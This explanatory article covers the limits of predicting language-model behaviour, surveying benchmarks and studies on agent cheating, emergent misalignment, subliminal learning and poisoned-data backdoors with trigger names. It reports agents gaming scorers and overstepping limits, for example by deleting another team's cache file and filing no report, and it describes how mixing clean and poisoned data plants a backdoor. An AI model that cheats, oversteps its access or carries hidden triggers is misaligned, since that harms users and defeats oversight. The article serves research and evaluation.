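# Uncertainty in Predicting the Behaviour of Language Models from Their Training, Instructions and Judges

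## What does it mean to predict how a language model will behave?

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one and adds it to the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions. Many such models now also work as agents, running commands, editing files and operating other software over many steps with little supervision. People who build, buy or regulate these systems want to predict what the models will do. Developers choose nearly everything that goes into a model and can forecast some things about the result very well, but other things surprise them.

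Two of Google's models show how widely behaviour can differ within one developer's range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company opened in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating, or reward hacking, covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one example, an agent whose job was to free space in a build cache, a store of files that programming teams share, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

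Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even though the margins in this test are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If only the 25 scenarios count as independent evidence, the margin around Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is about 19 points either way, which still leaves it far above Gemini 4 Neon. Most of the difference must come from how Google made the two models. A customer who had tested only one of them would have had no good way to guess the other's rate. Even within the Gemini 4 family, scores range from 8.0% to 19.5%.

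### From training to score

A score like 8.0% stands at the end of a chain with three links:

```
weights = Training(data, architecture, hyperparameters, seed)
output  ~ Model(weights, prompt, temperature)
score   = Judge(output)
```

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that the model uses to turn a text into probabilities for the next token.

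Training starts from roughly random weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The average error in those predictions is called the loss. Pretraining yields a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Gray Swan traces much cheating to rewards. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's explanation that when training rewards a model for passing a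 check, the model can learn to pass the check and skip the task.

Training has four inputs. The data are the texts used in pretraining and the examples and tasks used in post-training. The architecture is the design of the network, including its size (the number of weights). Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. The random seed is a number that determines the chance elements, including the starting weights and the order of the data. A training run is one complete execution of training with these inputs, and it produces one set of weights.

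The second link turns weights into text. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher one it picks less likely tokens more often. Each token changes the probabilities of those that follow, so the same weights and prompt can produce quite different answers.

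The last element is the judge, which turns an output into a score. The judge can be a person, a model or, for questions with a fixed answer, a simple program with an answer key. A score therefore depends on the prompts and the standard of judgement as well as the model. CheatBench, a rival test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11%, whereas Gray Swan measured 4.1%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* also lists Muse Spark 1.3, the runner-up on CheatBench, at 39%, while the best seven models on Gray Swan's test all stayed below 8%. The two tests differ in both their tasks and their standards, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone which is closer to a customer's own experience.

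### An average, an answer, a rare event

"Predicting behaviour" can mean at least three things, and a method that does well at one can be useless for another.

On a test made up of many items, such as questions, prompts or cases, a model's output for each item has some probability of passing the judge. Buyers comparing two products usually look at the average score, which is the mean of these probabilities. Someone who depends on the answer to one particular question needs the probability for that item, or better still the answer itself, and the average is a weak guide to either. For example, one model might have an even chance of getting each item right, while another always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. Both average 50%, but a user can learn which questions are safe to ask only with the second model, because the first is equally likely to fail on any of them.

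Gray Swan's headline numbers have the same ambiguity. The 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon is a mean over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8.0%, and so would a model that cheated in 8% of its runs in every scenario. An engineer could keep the first model from being used in those two scenarios, but no such restriction would help with the second, because it would cheat equally often in all of them.

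Rare behaviour is a third target, and for safety it often matters most. Gray Swan says it aims for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model with the lowest rate in the test, cheated in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, an agent with a thousand such opportunities a day would cheat about eight times a day. Yet a tester who made 100 independent runs of a model with a true rate of 0.8% would have about a 45% chance of seeing no cheating, and would need about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. These figures also assume that the tester's scenarios resemble the ones the agent will meet at work. If a behaviour appears only under conditions that no test includes, more runs of the same test will not find it.

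Good behaviour in one respect doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's results for attacks that slip hostile instructions into an agent's prompts. The attacks succeeded in only 2.3% of attempts against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates put Google near the top of that table, but the seven models that ranked best for avoiding cheating all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

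### Why a prediction fails

Sometimes the forecaster lacks a fact that somebody else has. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* described tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find strings of text hidden inside simulated computer systems. All five cheated, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. The institute uses "cheating" for the action and does not mean to imply an intent to deceive. It found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating, though with only five models a weak link could have gone unnoticed. It thought the details of the training techniques, including alignment training, mattered a good deal. If the institute is right, outsiders are at a disadvantage in predicting cheating, because they can measure capability themselves but must rely on the developer to describe the training.

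More disclosure would remove this kind of ignorance. Outsiders can already learn more when they know how two models are related. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two sibling DeepSeek models on identical tasks and could link the higher rate of cheating in one to reinforcement learning.

Disclosure does much less to reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance. Chance enters through the seed, through every token the software draws, and through the judge's verdict if the judge is itself a language model. In principle, a developer who has recorded the seed and controls every detail of the hardware can replay a run exactly, but this reproduces a known result rather than forecasting a new one. Before the run, the best available prediction is a probability distribution over outcomes, which developers can learn by repeating the process.

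A result can also be sensitive to a choice, which is easy to confuse with chance. The choice may be fully known and involve no randomness, yet a small change in it can move the result further than anyone had reason to expect, or in the wrong direction. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, added an instruction not to cheat to a set of hacking exercises for 22 models, and then a harsher version with explicit penalties. Cheating fell a good deal overall, but the harsher version increased it in four models. Nobody could have identified those four just by reading the instruction, and finding them took trials with different wordings.

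A developer who knows the whole recipe therefore still faces two of these difficulties. The developer can list the data, the hyperparameters and the rewards, train small trial versions first, and inspect checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. These are large advantages. But nobody has found a general shortcut through the function called Training above, so developers have to run a recipe and test the resulting model to learn in detail what it produces. An outsider lacks the recipe as well. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon as a model with closed weights, so its customers can do little more than send it prompts and read the replies. They do know what they will ask the model to do, and an insider's forecast can fail because Google lacks that information.

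### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to state clearly that developers could forecast a large model's loss very accurately, but not which specific abilities it would have, what inputs would bring those abilities out, or what it would write in reply. Developers forecast the loss from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of earlier models.

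A well-known example of an ability that appears only in larger models is arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion weights scored under 30%, and the full model of 280 billion scored 60%. Over the same ranges, the loss fell smoothly. Someone who had seen only the small versions of GPT-3 would have had no reason to expect the large one to add, although the gap between 13 billion and 175 billion weights is too wide to show how sudden the change was.

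A language model's loss can be easier to predict than its specific abilities because the loss is an average over an enormous variety of text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to doing them competently while the average hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season.

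Their other argument is that the input is open-ended. The company behind the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject. A product with one apparent purpose therefore gave access to the whole of GPT-3. The developer of a model like this does not have a complete list of its abilities, because nobody has tried all the inputs. This argument does not depend on GPT-3, which is long obsolete, or on three-digit addition, which is no longer a serious test.

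Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues made predictability a research aim in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They want people to be able to anticipate the key indicators of whether a system is fit for use, such as its performance and safety, and they hold that this predictability should take priority over performance. On that view, a somewhat weaker system whose failures people can foresee may be worth more than a stronger one that fails without warning. This is a value judgement, and a buyer who can easily check every output might reasonably reject it.

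A more formal account came in 2026. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, treat the prompt, the output and the judge's interpretation as three stretches of one random process. A person wants to know the capital of Scotland. The wording might be a full question or just "capital scotland"; the model might reply with a sentence, a single word or "Glasgow"; and a reader then makes something of the reply. Every possible course of events is a path through a branching tree. If x is the prompt, y the output and z the interpretation, the probability of a path is

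```
p(x) · p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)
```

where the upright bar means "given". Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Say that two wordings are equally common, and that the model answers correctly 95% of the time with one and 85% with the other. Its true accuracy is then 90%. If the judge accepts 98% of correct answers and also lets through 10% of wrong ones, the measured score is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 89.2%. That is very close to the truth, although one wording produces three times as many errors as the other and the judge makes mistakes of both kinds.

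The formula takes the model as given, but Herbold and Lemmerich point out that the model is uncertain too, since it depends on architecture, size, training parameters and data. They call this model uncertainty, and including it would make every probability in the tree conditional on the weights. They use "measurement uncertainty" for what comes from the analyst's decisions, such as which outputs to sample and whether "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" count as the same answer. They sketch both extensions without working them out, and they do not measure how large any of these uncertainties are. They ask anyone who reports the uncertainty of a model's answers to state which parts of the process they held fixed and which they varied. They also note that researchers have hardly begun to study the final stage formally, so it is unclear whether readers and judges reduce a model's uncertainty or increase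 it.

Herbold and Lemmerich choose not to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to chance, because the calculation is the same for both. That seems right for the calculation, but the distinction is still useful for deciding what to do next, since publishing a recipe helps with missing knowledge and repeating a run helps with chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many experiments on predictability come down to whether two things agree: two judges on the same outputs, two models on the same items, two training runs of one recipe. The share of cases on which they agree is a misleading measure when one verdict is far more common than the other, and with rare behaviour it always is. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

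```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall proportion of each verdict but assigned the verdicts to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each look at the same 100 outputs, each call 94 of them safe, and agree on 90. That is only slightly more agreement than chance would produce. By chance alone, both would say "safe" in 0.94 × 0.94 of cases and "unsafe" in 0.06 × 0.06, which adds up to 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. The raters agree that 89 outputs are safe. Of the 11 that at least one rater called unsafe, both flagged only one, and each flagged five that the other passed.

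If each rater had called half the outputs safe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Statisticians have long argued about whether a measure should depend so heavily on how common the verdicts are, so it is sensible to look at the counts too. The same arithmetic applies to models. If two models each answer 94% of items correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 90%, they share only one mistake in every 11 items that at least one of them gets wrong, so knowing where one fails would help very little in predicting where the other will.

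## How far does training data reveal what a model will do?

Training data seem to be the best of the training inputs for predicting what a model will do, because a developer can read them. They are usually a good guide to intended behaviour. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model on good answers to medical questions can expect better answers to such questions. Predictions from the data are much less reliable for behaviour that nobody intended.

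*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example. An earlier team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 names that appear in Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) and have since fallen out of use. The model took on a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects too, although anyone reading the training examples would have expected it only to give old names for birds.

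### Many rules fit the same examples

The answers in that dataset fit two different rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer like an American of the 1830s", so the examples alone don't determine which rule the model will follow elsewhere. That depends on the model's starting weights and how the training algorithm changes them. The same bird names had a much weaker effect on models with open weights, so knowing the dataset's effect on GPT-4.1 would not have been enough to reliably predict its effect on another model.

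In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Although nothing in the data dealt with violence or power, the model sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

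As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned, so neither the programming format nor the extra training can explain the change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, and asked both versions to complete a sentence about what they would do after a betrayal. The secure-code version's completion was about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version's described hunting the person down with a gun. A reader comparing the two training sets would have found security flaws in only one, and would have had little reason to expect different answers about friendship.

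Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the insecure-code model's headline misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how the model would answer a new question. The effect is still real, since the secure-code model showed no such misalignment, but the insecure-code model usually answered normally. Replications have had mixed results. Alignment fell in all four model families in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), while Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models.

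A model's behaviour can depend on superficial properties of its training data as well as on the content. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model broadly misaligned, as earlier work would suggest. The safe advice seemed to reverse this within 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This seemed to show that the misalignment was shallow and the realignment durable.

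But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote them to a similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. This greatly weakens claims about how easily training can reverse the misalignment, but not the original finding that narrow bad data can cause broad misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. It also poses a problem for predicting behaviour by reading the training data. An auditor checking for safety would have passed both sets of sensible financial advice, which differed mainly in length, yet they led to models with different weaknesses.

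### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Length is easy to measure once somebody thinks to check it, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a person could study every example and find nothing wrong.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues give one model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls. The student often acquires the preference anyway. It names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Code and written-out reasoning can carry a preference in the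 same way, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that also process images.

The instruction changes the teacher's internal state, which changes the probability of every token, including numbers. The effect is too small to notice in any one list, but it is present across thousands. One explanation is that, because the student began as an identical copy of the teacher, the easiest way for training to reproduce the altered numbers may be to make roughly the same internal change, which also favours owls. Another is that particular numbers and words are linked inside the model, so making "owl" more likely also makes some numbers more likely. Feng and colleagues review these and other accounts, and researchers still disagree about which is right.

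Subliminal learning often fails. It is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Later experiments, including some by Feng and colleagues, found weak transfer even between different base models, although Cloud and colleagues had thought that number lists required a shared one. Subliminal learning also requires enough distinct examples, and repeating a small set many times does not make up for having too few.

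The method of fine-tuning can greatly change what a model learns from the same data. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they updated all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they froze the original weights and trained only a low-rank adapter, which is a very small set of additional weights, the figure was 87%. Adapters are popular because they save memory, and here they made this side effect more likely even though they restrict how far a model can change. Full fine-tuning did eventually pass on the preference, but it took orders of magnitude more data.

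So the same files can produce a habit at a rate of 3% or 87%, and a reader could not tell which from the files alone. A tester can also miss a transfer that has happened. When Feng and colleagues asked for a favourite animal in one word, many of these students replied "Qwen", the name of their own model family, yet still mentioned the teacher's animal in ordinary answers.

### Adding data can create an effect

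The main experiment of Clarke and colleagues contradicts the idea that the effects of training data add up. If they did, a developer could test each batch separately and sum the results. Harmless batches would stay harmless when combined, and a large amount of clean data would dilute a small amount of bad data.

Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model fine-tuned on these "poisoned" lists alone never answered in German, whoever was asking. They then mixed the poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the teacher had written for other users without the instruction about German. A student fine-tuned on the mixture answered 72.0% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it mentioned another name or no name. Behaviour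 that appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature is called a backdoor, and the feature is its trigger.

Students that trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German, so the extra training does not explain the result. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of the answers were in German. Clarke and colleagues also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the proportion that were poisoned. The share of answers in German peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

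They found the same pattern in three other settings:

| Training examples | What they counted, with the trigger present | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | Answers in a nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Cheating on small tasks | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |

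The last row matters most for safety, although its effect is the smallest. Its poisoned examples came with an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Developers use such prompts in the hope that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. This partly worked, since misalignment under a normal prompt stayed near the untrained model's 4.3%. Under the inoculation prompt, however, the mixture more than doubled the rate. A developer who had tested the poisoned data alone would have seen almost no effect.

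Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because each poisoned list has two features the teacher's trait could attach to: the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael. The task is a much larger feature, so training can fit the examples with the smallest change by attaching the trait to it. The trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so when they are added to the mixture, that solution no longer fits and training attaches the trait to Michael instead.

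They turn this into a simple regression model. If L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when somebody mentions Michael in conversation, then

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))
```

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76, whereas adding any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. The closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% proves little, because they chose the constants freely, but the formula does get the general pattern right. When they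 replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. They disappeared as well when the researchers removed the names from the prompts.

The formula cannot explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them. The language experiments also used only two small models, and nearly all of them used adapters. Clean data had different effects in other settings. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier subliminal-learning experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer. In another experiment, about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data surrounded them. Clean data can therefore weaken an effect, leave it unchanged or cause it to appear, so a developer who buys or collects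 data in batches can infer little about the final mixture from a clean result for one batch.

The order of the data can matter too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text that described harmful requests, showed unsafe draft replies and criticised them. All six then had the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, they scored within about a point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability, so most developers would have treated them as interchangeable.

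The copies diverged at the next stage, when Lu and colleagues gave every copy the same preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The answer pairs were about helpfulness and had not been chosen to affect safety, but refusal of harmful requests fell in both main copies, by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 in the copy with safety text. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap. Refusal fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

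This would have been hard to foresee from reading the six sources. One source, a collection of writing about values and rules for AI models, contained more explicit language of refusal than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Even a complete inventory of the data would not have been enough, because the order of training also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 34.8 points in the copy that had the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the copy that had it first.

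The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests. Its protection faded as the final stretch became a smaller share of pretraining, from an advantage of 9.1 points when the stretch was 1% of the earlier training to 3.0 points at 0.1% and about half a point at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point advantage is within the variation between seeds. The experiment shows that a final stretch of 1% can matter, but it doesn't show how much it matters in a large commercial model, because all these models had only about a billion weights.

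### Forecasting behaviour before training

Several teams have tried to forecast a dataset's effect before training on it. Given these results, training the model and testing it would be sensible, but training costs money and creates the misaligned model that the developer wanted to avoid.

The easiest way to predict a model's behaviour from its training data is to search the data for warning signs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Data to Behavior*, on datasets with a hidden preference for pandas, the UK, New York City or Ronald Reagan. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything, even though the researchers explained subliminal learning to GPT-4o and told it which preference to look for. Both checks gave a predicted rate of 0% for every dataset, including one that raised a model's preference for Reagan from 9.4% to 98.4%.

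Visible flaws in the training data give a reader more evidence, but even strong models use it poorly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question, leading language models read 100 training examples and gave a probability. The score was the chance that a case in which the misbehaviour increased received a higher probability than a case in which it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

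Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the question into parts. One model searches the dataset and writes a short report on anything corrupting in it. A second model rates how consistently the data push towards the behaviour in question, and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A statistical formula combines these two ratings with how often this misbehaviour followed fine-tuning in other models and how often the target model already shows it. The system scored 0.80 on datasets and stronger models not used to fit the formula. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four numbers, so most of the improvement came from the numbers, although the formula produced more accurate probabilities.

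This is a real but modest advance. The mean squared error of the system's probabilities was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have given an error of about 0.17. The system predicts only whether a noticeable increase will occur, not how large it will be. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed no clear benefit.

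None of this helps with lists of numbers, where there is nothing for a reader to find. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at what the data do inside the model before any training. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They run the untrained model on the training examples, record the hidden state at the end of each example, and average these over the dataset. Then they ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of the average to its hidden states as it answers:

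```
new state = old state + α × (average state over the training examples)
```

The number α sets the strength of the push. How often the answers now show the preference is the forecast, and no weights have changed. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
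| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method gets the direction right more often than not, which is much better than the zeros from keywords and reading, but its estimates of the size of the change are unreliable. The forecast for the UK was off by 2 percentage points and the one for Reagan by 76, and a developer could not have told from the forecasts which to trust. For New York City, the direction was wrong too. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference lowered the New York City rate to 0.8%, so most of the drop probably came from fine-tuning itself.

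The choice of strength, α, also makes the sizes harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Their stated aim was to bring out the trait as much as possible before the text became incoherent. Keeping the highest rate can never produce a forecast of a decrease, because a strength of 0 gives the untrained model's own rate.

Mixed datasets are probably also a problem. Wang and colleagues tested only datasets in which every example carried the preference. Adding clean examples moves the average towards the clean ones, so the method would probably predict weaker behaviour, but in the German experiment clean examples made the behaviour much stronger. It is also unclear how a single average added to every prompt could represent a habit that appears only for Michael.

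The method's main advantage is speed. For pandas and Qwen3-14B, a forecast took 449 seconds on one graphics processor and fine-tuning took 2,519. Across the four reported comparisons, forecasting took about 10% to 27% as long as fine-tuning. The saving hardly matters for jobs this small, since a developer can fine-tune the model in 42 minutes and see the actual result. It would matter for a very large training run, but Wang and colleagues did not test the method on one.

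Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, take up a related problem, the side effects of values that developers instil on purpose. Training a model to be more considerate might make it less honest, for instance. They drew 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 49 of them they fine-tuned four base models, one value at a time and with two different training methods. They then tested each result in scenarios where two values conflict, and compared how often the model acted on a given value before and after. The effect of training on one value upon another is

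```
G = (after − before) / (1 − before)    if the rate rose
G = (after − before) / before          if the rate fell
```

If a model acted honestly in 60% of the scenarios before training on consideration and in 80% afterwards, G is 0.5, because training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the rate instead fell from 60% to 30%, G is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues predict G without this training by representing each value as a direction inside the model. In one version, the direction is the model's average internal state when processing answers that support the value, minus its average when processing answers that oppose it. If the directions for two values are similar, training on one should tend to promote the other. They compared these similarities with the measured effects by rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree in order. The best methods of this type reached 0.45, while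 comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05, which is almost no correlation. No method based on similarity could exceed about 0.89, because it gives a pair of values the same score whichever one is trained, while training on consideration may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects consideration.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means the method would put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the written descriptions. The method predicts only the order of effects. A given similarity does not correspond to a specific change in percentage points, and without further calibration it does not even determine whether a value will gain or lose. The method also uses generic examples of each value rather than the actual training files, so it cannot detect a hidden preference or an accidental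 pattern in length in a particular dataset.

A predicted ranking can still be useful for deciding what to test first. Liu and colleagues drew up 64 sets of six values, fine-tuned a model on each set, and then inserted text into the conversation that made the model seem to have already acted against those values. Models trained on sets with more similar directions held to their values more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between written descriptions was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance with 64 models. A developer choosing between many sets could use the directions to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to train a model on each shortlisted set and test it.

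## What do a model's size and architecture tell us about its behaviour?

A developer who has settled on the training data still has to choose the size of the model and its design. Size is the easiest training input to forecast from, as long as the forecast concerns the loss. The standard scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

```
L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k
```

Here L is the loss on text the model has not seen, p is the number of weights and d is the number of training tokens. The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every next word someone else will write. The term a/p^i is the extra loss from having too few weights, and b/d^k is the extra loss from too little text. A developer trains a range of small models, fits the five constants e, a, i, b and k to their losses, and then puts in the p and d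 of the large model to predict its loss.

Suppose that both exponents, i and k, are 0.3. Ten times as many weights would halve the size term, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5, but would leave the data term as it was. Beyond some point, a bigger model without more text is a waste of money. The cost of training, counted in arithmetic operations, is about 6 × p × d. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the loss for a developer who divides a budget c between weights and text in the best possible way:

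```
L − e  is proportional to  c^(−ik/(i + k))
```

If both exponents are 0.3, the power of c is −0.15, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about a hundred times as much computing. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found this slow, steady decline across seven orders of magnitude.

Architecture and data recipe affect the formula's constants but are not variables in it, so a developer who changes either one has to fit the law again. The fitting can also go wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of text, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers followed the earlier advice for a while, so GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on too little text for their size. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which weights to count. Lourie and colleagues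 found that small models follow a clear law only after very thorough hyperparameter tuning.

### From loss to a task score

Customers rarely care about the loss. They care about downstream tasks, which are tests of things people use a model for, such as answering questions or writing code. To forecast a score on such a task, developers often chain two formulas. The scaling law gives the loss, L, and an S-shaped curve turns it into a score:

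```
score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(s × (L − m)))
```

The floor is roughly the score expected from guessing, the ceiling is the highest score the curve allows, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and s sets how steep the curve is.

The second formula is much less reliable than the first, partly because most scores have a threshold. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets a mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. If the probability of the right option rises from 5% to 24% while a wrong option stays at 25%, the model still gets nothing, but at 26% it gets the full mark. A loss measured on the right answer would fall throughout that rise.

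Averaging over tokens hides information too. If half the tokens in a test text are names and half are numbers, a model with a loss of 1 on the names and 3 on the numbers has the same average loss, 2, as a model with the reverse. But the second model is probably much better at arithmetic.

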